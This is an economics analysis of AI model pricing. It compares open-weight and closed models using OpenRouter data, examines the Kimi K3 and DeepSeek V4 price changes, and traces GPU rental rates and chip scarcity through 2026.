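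Open models limit the price of closed ones, but that limit can be far above the open models' own price. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who also argue that open models set a price ceiling, compare MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, priced at $25. A ceiling more than twenty times the open price still leaves plenty of room for profit.

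The ceiling also protects buyers less when chips are scarce. In the example, the open model saves them $4.50 at a rent of $3 but only $2 at a rent of $8, because the higher rent also raises the open model's price. Stratechery describes the real shortage as a "price umbrella" over the industry. In its view, Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they would if they had enough chips, which makes Chinese models look cheap even though they probably cost no less to run. If that is right, new data centres may do more to lower closed prices than new open models would.

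Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, supports the ceiling argument with the theory of contestable markets. According to this theory, the threat of entry is enough to make even a monopolist charge competitive prices, if a newcomer could enter quickly, undercut it and leave without losing its investment. Alderson expects that if the leading developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, huge numbers of customers would switch to open models, especially for easier work.

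The theory requires sunk costs, meaning costs that a company can't recover if it leaves, to be close to zero. Training a leading model has large sunk costs, as Alderson acknowledges. But a host that downloads an open model doesn't pay for its training, because the developer already has. The host can also rent chips and stop renting them when the business is no longer profitable. Hosting existing open models is therefore fairly contestable when chips are available, but developing the next model isn't.

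This discipline depends on a steady supply of new open models. Alderson compares them to generic drugs, which force drug companies to cut prices on old medicines and look for better ones. But generic drugs appear when patents expire, and nobody has to release a model's weights. If releases stop, the best open model will fall further behind, which will increase the quality premium and raise the ceiling.

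If new open models keep being released, closed developers have to keep improving theirs. Suppose a new open model is worth $8 to buyers, up from $6 for the old one, and needs no more chips than before. At a chip rent of $3, the closed model's price ceiling drops from $5.50 to $3.50, and its markup drops to $0.50. At a rent of $6, its developer can't charge enough to cover the chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

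The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers speaking at a September 2026 conference credited both open models and cheaper models from Anthropic and OpenAI with holding down their bills. Closed developers also compete with each other, so it's hard to tell how much of any price cut is due to open models.

### When buyers differ

Real buyers differ, and many send different tasks to different models. Semafor reported in June 2026 that some customers used the most capable models only for complex work and open ones for the rest, which cut their spending by up to 95%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that customers similarly use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. It infers that demand responds only weakly to price, but the evidence doesn't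 support that inference. The study compares different models, and better models tend to both cost more and attract more use, so the comparison doesn't show how customers would react if one model's price rose.

The closed developer's best price depends on how much buyers differ in the value they place on its model's extra quality. Suppose chip rent is $3 and the extra quality is worth $1 to one buyer, $4 to another and $20 to a third. They would pay at most $2.50, $5.50 and $21.50 for the closed model. It costs $3 to run, so the first buyer will use the open model. At a price of $5.50, the developer sells to the other two and makes $5 in total. At $21.50, it sells only to the third buyer but makes $18.50. If it has to set a single price, it therefore makes more by not serving the second buyer. If it could charge each of the two the most they would pay, it would make $21.

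In practice the developer can't see what an answer is worth to each buyer. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out what a monopolist should do in this situation. The answer is a menu of plans that leads buyers to sort themselves. A buyer may have thousands of tasks of different value, but under the paper's assumptions one number, θ, is enough to describe overall demand. A later version of the theory writes it as:

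θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−σ)) di)^(1−σ)

Here wᵢ is the value of accuracy on task i. The parameter σ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when extra tokens keep helping for longer. Two buyers with the same θ will choose the same plan, even if one writes code and the other drafts contracts.

The developer would like to charge heavy users more, but they can always pick a smaller plan. It therefore makes the smaller plans less generous than would be efficient. It increases the quality of each plan, Q, only until the cost of a further improvement, C′(Q), equals

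h(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

where F(θ) is the share of buyers with lower demand and f(θ) is how common buyers of this type are. The term after the minus sign is what the developer gives up on heavier users when it improves a plan for lighter ones. It is zero for the heaviest users, who get the efficient amount. Buyers for whom h(θ) is negative get no plan at all.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, buyers' demand ranges from 0 to 1, and the developer excludes those below one third. A buyer with demand of 0.5 pays an upfront fee of 0.08 and twice the marginal cost for each token. A buyer with demand of 1 pays 0.71 upfront and the marginal cost for each token. According to the paper's abstract, more intensive users face higher markups, but under its formulas they pay a larger upfront fee and a lower markup per token.

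In the revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, buyers commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost. Many real plans work roughly this way. In *How should AI be priced?*, a 2026 interview by the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin points to Anthropic's subscriptions, which range from $20 to $200 a month and offer the same family of models but different amounts of use.

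The theory is less convincing for sales to software developers, who pay a flat price per token. Smolin takes flat prices as a sign that companies are putting growth before profit, because such prices maximise the total value of the market. But flat prices do this only if they equal marginal cost. Even the 33% gross margin that the press reported for OpenAI in 2025 would mean revenue of about one and a half times the cost of serving customers, which suggests prices above marginal cost. Large customers also negotiate private contracts, which the 2025 paper predicts will include volume discounts.

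A cheap open rival changes the closed developer's best menu. In conference slides on the theory, Bergemann and colleagues add an open model that hosts sell at marginal cost, and let buyers split their tasks between it and the closed model. Buyers with low demand then use only the open model. Buyers in the middle get just enough from the closed developer that adding open tokens isn't worthwhile. Buyers with high demand get the same amount from the closed developer as they would without the rival. Smolin explains in the interview that the closed developer's best response is to lower prices for mid-range users.

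OpenAI's behaviour in July 2026 fits this prediction fairly well. It cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*. Luna was already much cheaper than Sol, whose list price was $30 when Kimi K3 came out.

The result in the slides assumes that fine-tuning doesn't improve the open model. This is a strong assumption, because the freedom to fine-tune is one of the main reasons to download weights. A company with valuable private data might get more from an open model it has fine-tuned than from a better closed one, and the closed developer could lose some of its most profitable customers.

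### Switching costs, hosts and chip supply

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* finds that open models are 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Switching costs are one possible reason. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say that changing models takes only a change of settings, but if that were all that mattered, models of equal quality would sell for similar prices. In the example, if leaving the closed model costs a buyer $1 per million tokens, its developer can raise both its ceiling and its markup by $1.

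The assumption that many hosts compete holds up better, at least for established open models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 models every day for 90 days and counted 732 changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones. Competition between hosts should produce this pattern, although the data don't show why any price changed.

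Even so, some hosts sell above their own cost. Stratechery gives an example of three suppliers that can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 per unit. If buyers want 25 units at $20, the price has to be $20 to bring in the most expensive supplier. That supplier makes no profit, while the other two make $10 and $5 per unit. Hosts that run the same weights can also have very different costs. The price of using an open model will therefore be close to the cost of the least efficient host that the market still needs, and a more efficient host can make a good profit even though all its competitors have the same model.

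Large customers can limit that profit by running the model themselves. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) estimates that this costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on rented chips, if the chips are always busy.

The least realistic assumption is that chip rent doesn't depend on what happens to the models. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent of Nvidia's H100 rose 40% in 2026, partly because of demand for Claude and the open models GLM and Kimi. A good open model can therefore raise costs for everyone, including the companies that host it. GLM's developer, Zhipu, raised the price of its GLM coding plan by at least 30% in February 2026, which TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China's LLM Price Jump* (2026) links to rising costs and demand. DeepSeek announced a "significant" price rise in August, a week after OpenAI's price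 cut, so the price gap between open and closed models can narrow both because open models become more expensive and because closed ones become cheaper.

More chips would bring rents down again. In the original example, each $1 fall in chip rent lowers the closed price by $0.50 and raises the closed markup by $0.50, so buyers and the closed developer share the gain equally. Chip owners bear all the loss.

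## What prices and usage show about open and closed models

Open models cost far less than closed models with similar test scores, but customers still spend most of their money on closed ones. The evidence comes mainly from OpenRouter, which publishes each host's prices and the number of tokens customers buy. The fullest study of these data is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a December 2025 paper by the economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng. It compares prices with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

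### The price gap at equal test scores

The paper's headline figure, that open models are about 90% cheaper, comes from a regression on 152 models. It predicts the logarithm of a model's input price from its index score, whether its weights are open, and several other features. The coefficient on open weights is −2.00, which converts to a price difference of about 87%:

1 − e^(−2.00) = 0.865

Other versions of the regression give 85% to 91%. The standard error is 0.458, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 94%. Open models are clearly cheaper, but the size of the gap is uncertain. This version compares models from the same developer, so it relies on companies that offer both open and closed models, such as Google and OpenAI. A shorter 2026 version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* repeats the figure of about 90%.

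Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, got a similar result with a simpler method. They averaged OpenRouter prices from the summer of 2025, weighted by usage, and found $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. This comparison doesn't hold quality constant, but the difference was modest. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, the open models in use scored on average 90% as high as the closed ones.

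Competition between hosts explains part of the gap. For example, 16 hosts were selling DeepSeek-V3 at the time. But among open models, the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation in price, based on a correlation of −0.23 between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price.

Hosts of the same open model also charge very different prices. Demirer and his co-authors measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a model's prices divided by their average. The coefficient was usually close to zero for closed models, because contracts generally fix the price, but it reached 1.7 for some open models. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but the economists still found the spread surprisingly large for identical weights.

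### Shares of tokens and revenue

From May to September 2025, open models handled 21% of OpenRouter's tokens but earned only 4% of the revenue, according to Nagle and Yue. They estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price any host charged. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in about $2.7 million on the platform and DeepSeek's about $76,000.

The token share is less certain than these averages suggest. The introduction to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* puts the open share "consistently below 30%", but the paper's results show it rising from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. The economists attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model for programming. Nagle and Yue's figures for the same platform stay between 15% and 30% from May to September.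 The two papers may treat free requests differently or classify different models as open, but neither explains the discrepancy.

Use of open models grew much larger in 2026. In August, DeepSeek's V4 Flash became the fastest-growing model ever by token usage, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026). Yicai cites OpenRouter data showing 11.31 trillion tokens for the old and new versions of V4 Flash. OpenRouter's total for all models in 2025 was a little over 100 trillion.

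Those tokens brought in very little money. Even if DeepSeek had charged its output price of $0.28 per million for all of them, they would have brought in about $3.2 million. Anthropic would earn about the same from 63 billion output tokens at $50 per million, the price of Claude Fable 5 in August. An open model can therefore process more than 150 times as many tokens as a closed one and earn no more. Rankings by tokens show where chips are being used, but they are a poor guide to who is making money.

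### What OpenRouter misses

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles roughly 0.3% to 1% of the market for tokens sold to software developers. Many of its customers are start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. Its data exclude chatbot subscriptions, contracts signed directly with closed developers, and open models that companies run on their own chips.

Nagle and Yue argue that their sample probably overstates the use of open models, because people who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are more likely to experiment, and OpenRouter makes switching easy. This argument is reasonable for tokens that hosts sell but weaker for total use, because a bank that runs an open model in its own data centre doesn't appear in the data. The bank pays no one for tokens, so its absence distorts the usage share more than the revenue share.

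Demirer and his co-authors checked some of their findings against customer records from Microsoft's cloud, which has more large companies among its customers. Only OpenAI's models were widely used there during the period, so those records can't show how much established companies use open models.

Posted prices can also be misleading because hosts give large discounts on input they have already processed. The 2025 OpenRouter data don't record how much of the input qualified. For AI agents, which repeatedly send the same text, the discount can affect the total cost more than the main price does.

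### The $24.8 billion of forgone savings

Nagle and Yue also estimated that customers across the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to cheaper open models with higher test scores.

They first looked at every closed model on OpenRouter in each week from June to August 2025, and searched for an open model that scored higher on a given test and cost less. For example, the open model Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. If they found such a model, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it. They repeated the exercise with four tests and three ways of choosing among several suitable open models. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of OpenRouter's revenue, with a median of 70.6%. Finally, they applied the median to an estimate of the whole market:

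$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

The market estimate may be much too high. It starts from spending of $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025, based on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, and assumes exponential growth. This implies that customers spent about $26.5 billion in the second half, three times as much. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* cites the same survey as showing that spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle. If these are annual rates, steady growth would give a total of about $9.5 billion for 2025, and the savings would be $6.7 billion. Nagle and Yue get larger markets with alternative methods that use data on Google's tokens and OpenAI's revenue, but they call all of these order-of-magnitude estimates.

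The 70.6% figure also depends on the assumptions that a single test score represents everything customers want from a model, that both models use the same number of tokens for each job, and that hosts can serve the extra customers without raising prices. Closed models handled about four times as many tokens as open ones, so a complete switch would require far more chips for open models. Some of those chips would come from the closed developers that lost customers, but rents and prices would be unlikely to stay the same during the switch.

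Some of the savings don't require open models. Nagle and Yue point out that many customers could have moved to a newer closed model that was both better and cheaper. Most of the $24.8 billion would be a transfer from closed developers to their customers.

Nagle and Yue treat the estimate as a measure of whatever besides price and test scores keeps customers with closed models, such as the cost of switching, rather than as proof that customers are irrational. On that reading, even $6.7 billion is a large sum, and it is evidence that AI models are not yet commodities.

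They also estimated that users of open models would have paid only 1.0% to 3.5% of total spending more if those models hadn't existed, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market. This estimate covers only people who used open models, so it leaves out any effect on the prices of closed models, which in theory could be the larger benefit.

### How buyers respond to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. The best estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* is −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 11% more tokens and earns roughly the same revenue.

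The estimate uses 32,539 daily observations of hosts selling the same open models. A simple comparison across all models gives −0.55, but better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides some of the effect of price. Comparing hosts of the same model removes that problem. OpenRouter's software sends more requests to cheaper hosts by default, so some of the remaining response to price does not come from customers' own decisions.

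The economists asked whether cheaper tokens would lead customers to spend more on AI in total, an effect called the Jevons paradox. This requires a market-wide elasticity stronger than −1. Many of the customers a host gains by cutting its price come from other hosts, so the market-wide elasticity must be weaker than −1.11. The economists therefore doubt that the paradox operates in the short run, but it may over several years, since companies need time to find new uses for AI.

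Taken literally, an elasticity of −1.11 would also give each host enormous market power. Under the textbook rule for a seller that maximises its current profit, the Lerner index equals 1 divided by the size of the elasticity:

L = 1 / 1.11 = 0.9

A host would then charge about ten times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe when a dozen others sell the same weights. More likely, customers take longer than a day to react, and a host that charged this much would lose most of its business within months.

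The most useful elasticity for judging closed developers' market power is how many customers leave a closed model when its price rises. The OpenRouter data can't show this because closed models' prices rarely change.

### Old abilities get cheaper while the best models don't

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, or halves roughly every three months. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reports a faster fall for models as good as the original GPT-4, about a thousandfold in two years, or 32-fold a year. The paper tracks the cheapest model in each range of scores, so one very cheap new model can lower the measured price by itself.

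The average price customers pay hasn't fallen in the same way. During 2025, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged from $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the token-weighted median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44, on a scale where the best model scored just over 0.7. In the journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the economists write that companies are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

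Developers usually keep a closed model's price constant while they sell it, and often charge the same for its successor. For example, Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But by August 2026, its Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

The two trends are compatible because they concern different products. The price of a fixed level of ability falls as smaller models reach it and more hosts compete to sell it, while each new closed release can restore the quality premium. A closed developer has to replace its model often to keep that premium. Nagle and Yue found that open models took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed score on GPQA in the first half of 2025, down from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024.

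### Kimi K3 after the release of its weights

Kimi K3 is a good test of whether copying drives price down to cost, because Moonshot AI was selling it before anyone else could. The company introduced it on 16 July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Other hosts could then offer the same model.

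Four months later, most hosts hadn't undercut Moonshot AI's output price. In late November, OpenRouter's price page for the model, *MoonshotAI*, listed 28 offers from 19 hosts. Ten offers were priced at exactly $3 for input and $15 for output. Output prices ranged from $9.50 to $22.50, with six offers below $15, 13 at exactly $15 and nine above it. Hosts with different chips, rents and numbers of customers wouldn't all arrive at exactly $15 if each based its price on its own costs, so they seem to have used the developer's price as a reference.

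Prices for input were much more competitive. For most offers, around 90% of the input qualified for the discount on text already processed. The hosts that list $3 for new input typically charge $0.30 for repeated input, so with 90% repetition the average input price is:

0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57

Customers paid an average of about $0.40 for input and $14.50 for output, weighted by each offer's share of tokens. The discount accounts for most of the difference between $3 and $0.40, and competition accounts for the rest. The offer with the largest share, 14.4% of tokens, cost $0.14 for input and $9.60 for output.

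The earlier estimate was that running K3 costs $0.14 to $0.62 per million tokens, counting input and output together. On the same basis, if 1% of tokens are output, the average OpenRouter customer paid about $0.54 per million and customers of the most popular offer paid about $0.24. Output may be more than 1% of tokens, which would raise both prices.

| | Per million tokens, input and output together |
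|---|---|
| Estimated chip cost | $0.14 to $0.62 |
| Most popular offer | $0.24 |
| Average of all offers | $0.54 |

The price customers actually paid was in the range of chip cost, although the list price did not show this. The most popular offer leaves little room for profit unless the host has cheap chips and keeps them busy. It also runs at about 110 tokens per second for each user, while the cost estimate assumes 50, and higher speeds cost more. A host that charges the average price and has cheap, busy chips could still earn a large markup.

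Artificial Analysis, which combines input and output prices using its own weighting, found a smaller effect from competition. The cheapest of the 17 hosts it compared charged $1.72 per million tokens for K3, about a quarter less than Moonshot AI's $2.31. That saving is far smaller than the 87% gap between open and closed models. Moonshot AI has since replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro, which costs $1.54 by the same measure, a third less than Moonshot AI charged for K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*.

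### DeepSeek's price rise

In August 2026, DeepSeek raised the prices of both its V4 models and began charging twice as much at busy times, even though anyone could download the models. It had launched them in April as Flash, a small model, and Pro, a larger one. In May it had made a temporary 75% discount on Pro permanent (karozieminski, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*).

| Price per million output tokens | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
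|---|---|---|
| At launch in April | $0.28 | $3.48 |
| After the discount in May | $0.28 | $0.87 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| From 16 August, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 |

For Pro, the increase largely undid the discount, though the new off-peak price is still well below the launch price. Flash had never had a discount, and its output price rose to 2.4 times the old level off-peak and 4.7 times at peak hours.

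The 40% rise in H100 rent during 2026 can't explain increases of this size. Nor can chip costs explain why the price depends on the time of day, since a chip costs its owner the same in the morning as at night. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. These 35 hours are about a fifth of the week and match the Chinese working day, which suggests that DeepSeek was short of capacity.

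DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). In July it had already announced a surcharge for peak hours to reduce the load on its servers (Rao, 2026, *DeepSeek is preparing users for a big price hike*). DeepSeek may also have wanted higher profits, since Rai mentions that it was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public. That could explain a higher price overall, but not the doubling at 9 a.m.

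If copying limits prices, other hosts should have been able to undercut DeepSeek, and at least one did. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists the same weights at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, below even DeepSeek's old prices. But Doubleword charges $0.02 for repeated input, while DeepSeek used to charge $0.0028. This makes a big difference for an agent, as the table shows for a job with one million input tokens, 90% of them repeated, and 10,000 output tokens.

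| Host | Cost of the job |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek before the rise | 1.9 cents |
| Doubleword | 2.9 cents |
| DeepSeek off-peak | 3.5 cents |
| DeepSeek peak | 7.0 cents |

Before August, DeepSeek was cheaper for this job despite its higher list prices. Now Doubleword is cheaper at any hour, though if 98% of the input is repeated, DeepSeek is still cheaper off-peak, at 1.8 cents compared with 2.3. If Doubleword covers its costs and DeepSeek's are no higher, running the model accounts for at most about 40% of DeepSeek's peak price in the table, so that price reflected demand for its chips more than their cost.

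Flash is easier to copy than K3 because it is much smaller. Flash has 284 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it fits on two B200 chips, whereas K3 needs two whole servers. This may be why Doubleword sells Flash below DeepSeek's price but sells K3 for the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot AI. Doubleword does offer K3 at half price to customers who can wait overnight.

After OpenAI's July price cut, its closed model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. DeepSeek was by then charging $0.44 and $1.32 for its open model Flash during peak hours, which total 35 a week. In those hours, Flash cost more per token from its own developer than Luna did from OpenAI.

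## How scarce computing power is, and who earns from it

Chip rental prices suggest that DeepSeek's capacity shortage was part of a wider one. Nebius, one of the newer clouds that specialise in AI chips ("neoclouds"), charged $2.95 an hour for an Nvidia H100 in May 2026 and $4.50 from 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Its price for the much newer B300 rose from $6.10 to $9.50. Hardware normally loses value as it ages, so the 53% rise in five months for the H100, which launched in 2022, suggests that customers couldn't get enough of the newer chips.

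The index company Silicon Data recorded a smaller rise in B200 rents, from about $5.30 in June to $6.94 by 21 November. The June figure comes from an unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, and the November figure from Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page, which also lists chip rents.

The shortage had started months earlier, but not every index showed it. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives this history of hourly rents for the H100.

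| 2026 | Composite index | On demand | On contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $2.82 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.50 to $2.05 |
| February | $2.83 | sold out | $1.80 to $2.35 |
| March | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00 to $2.70 |
| April | (none) | sold out | $2.10 to $2.70 |

The composite index barely moved, probably because many sellers kept their listed prices unchanged after they ran out of chips. Buyers had to sign contracts instead, and the middle of the contract range rose by about 35% in three months. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the going hourly rate for long contracts to be sure of getting chips.

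### Why the indexes disagree

There is no agreed price for an hour of chip time. When CF Benchmarks (2026) launched its own H100 index in July, it wrote that no transparent reference price was widely established. In April, SemiAnalysis priced an hour on the B200 at $3.68, and the index company Ornn priced it at $4.95, about a third higher. The H100 had at least four different prices in the autumn.

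| Measure of H100 rent | Date | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals from neoclouds | 16 October | $2.74 |
| Silicon Data's index | 21 November | $3.10 |
| Median advertised price, on demand | 12 to 18 October | $3.53 |
| Nebius' list price | from 1 October | $4.50 |

The first and third figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which cautions against comparing them directly. An advertised price is what a seller hopes to get from a walk-in customer, while a completed rental may include a discount for volume or a longer commitment. Ornn's index uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. This excludes asking prices that no one has paid, but a few urgent deals can move the index when few chips are being rented.

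SemiAnalysis's index combines advertised prices with surveys of contract prices and gives more weight to the largest cloud providers. It rejects sudden price jumps and, when a source stops reporting, temporarily reuses that source's last price. These rules remove errors but can make the index slow to reflect rapid price changes.

S&P Global publishes 16 prices a day rather than a single figure, through a service it launched on 1 December (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The service covers four Nvidia chips, each rented with or without the risk of interruption, and prices each combination both per chip-hour and per million output tokens.

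The choice of index matters more once contracts depend on it. Chowdhry reports that Ornn and the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange are planning futures that pay out according to Ornn's index. For someone renting 1,000 H100s for a year, the difference between $2.74 and $3.53 an hour comes to about $7 million.

### How much of the rent comes from scarcity

Contract length affects the price even more than the choice of index does. In *Adding It Up*, an October newsletter article, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) collected figures on what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity per year.

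| Commitment | Seller and buyer | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave, various | about $40 million |
| 3 years | IREN, recent contracts | over $20 million |
| 5 years | IREN to Nvidia | $18.2 to $18.7 million |
| 5 years | Nscale, average | $13.45 million |
| 5 years | IREN to Microsoft | $9.7 million |

Building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, before electricity, staff and interest. A short contract brings in roughly four times that building cost, and most of the difference is scarcity rent. Microsoft's contract brings in about as much as the building cost alone.

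The prices also hint at what the two sides expect. Suppose a buyer could rent a megawatt for $40 million this year, or sign for five years at $18.5 million a year. The two cost the same if rent in the other four years averages:

(5 × $18.5 million − $40 million) / 4 = $13.1 million

So a five-year buyer at that price is betting that rent will average more than $13 million, which is possible even if rent falls by almost two thirds. The calculation is rough, since the contracts date from different times and a seller will accept less in return for certainty. The $40 million also comes from a thin market. For most of 2026, well-financed developers and large clouds reserved nearly all new chips for five years, and few short rentals took place, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on SemiAnalysis' data.

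### The market eases in the autumn

Rents for some chips began to fall in mid-October, and more signs of easing appeared in late November. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, rents out large numbers of chips. It cut the price of small clusters of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15–15.50 per chip-hour to $10–12. Citing a SemiAnalysis note, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that this 20% to 35% cut brought small customers' prices down to roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid.

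Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200s. SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53. By then, B300 rents on Ornn's index had fallen 24% since mid-October, and B200 rents had fallen about 9% since early November.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Contract prices fell less than Ornn's spot prices. SemiAnalysis put the November drop in contract prices for the B300 and GB300 at 10%, the first monthly fall for most types of contract since it began keeping records.

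According to 华尔街见闻, SemiAnalysis argues that more chips became available and more deals went through, and does not think demand has weakened. An Nvidia programme is bringing over 600 megawatts to market through smaller cloud providers, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts without waiting for tenants, and a new US export rule has freed another 300 megawatts. A buyer can now reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate the price.

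The argument is sound but incomplete. If demand had collapsed, the number of deals should have fallen along with the price. But some of the new supply in the rental market comes from buyers who needed fewer chips than they expected. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say AI start-ups are quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had committed to.

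Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence of falling demand than it looks. A host should pay no more for an old chip than it would cost to get the same tokens from a new one:

highest rent for an old chip = rent of a new chip × (tokens from old chip ÷ tokens from new chip)

Silicon Data put the B300's rental price at $7.59 on 21 November. At that price, renting an H200 for $5 is worthwhile only if a B300 produces at most about 1.5 times as many tokens. Nvidia advertises a far bigger advantage for its newest systems, so a developer that can get new chips has little reason to keep the old ones. Paying the $6.53 market rate for an H200 makes sense mainly for customers who can't get B300s or whose work gains little from them.

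Musk says there are now two markets, with rents still rising sharply for big clusters with fast networks and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out big clusters. But he also offered to rent GB300s from others to run SpaceX's Grok model, provided they were already switched on. SpaceX seems to expect the shortage to ease in 2027, since it is discounting H200s for delivery next year while looking for GB300s today.

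Forecasts differ on how far the shortage will ease. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and the newer chips will be faster too. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects compute to stay scarce indefinitely because each new model opens up useful work faster than factories can add chips. He made this forecast before chip rents fell, in an interview that 龙 summarises in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. Patel may be right about the long run, but even a few months of oversupply would hurt chip owners with large debts.

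### Why tokens got cheaper while chips got dearer

Before the easing, chip rents and token prices had moved in opposite directions. According to Parekh, B200 rents had risen 48% since late August and Anthropic's token prices had fallen 49%. Other measures show smaller changes in the same directions over longer periods. Silicon Data's B200 index rose 31% between June and 21 November. The price companies actually pay for tokens fell 41% between March and early September, according to data from the spending-management company Ramp in Roytburg (2026), *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

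In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) concludes that the AI industry's costs are "underwater" and increasingly so. That doesn't follow from the two prices alone, because output per chip can change as well:

token price = (price ÷ cost) × chip rent ÷ tokens per chip-hour

If rent rises 48% and the token price falls 49%, then output per chip-hour must have grown faster than the ratio of price to cost, by a factor of

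1.48 / 0.51 = 2.9

If the markup stayed the same, each chip would have to produce almost three times as many tokens as it did three months earlier. If output per chip stayed the same, a developer that used to charge four times its cost would now charge only 1.4 times its cost. With the slower changes in the Silicon Data and Ramp figures, the factor is still 2.2 rather than almost three, though the two sets of figures cover different months.

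Some estimates come close to a threefold gain in a quarter. Patel says the cost of inference at equal quality falls about 60-fold a year, or 2.8-fold a quarter. Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year equals 1.9-fold a quarter. If output per chip grew only 1.9-fold, the ratio of price to cost would have to fall by about a third. The gross margin of the developer that charged four times its cost would then fall from 75% to 62%, a serious drop that would still leave its price above its cost.

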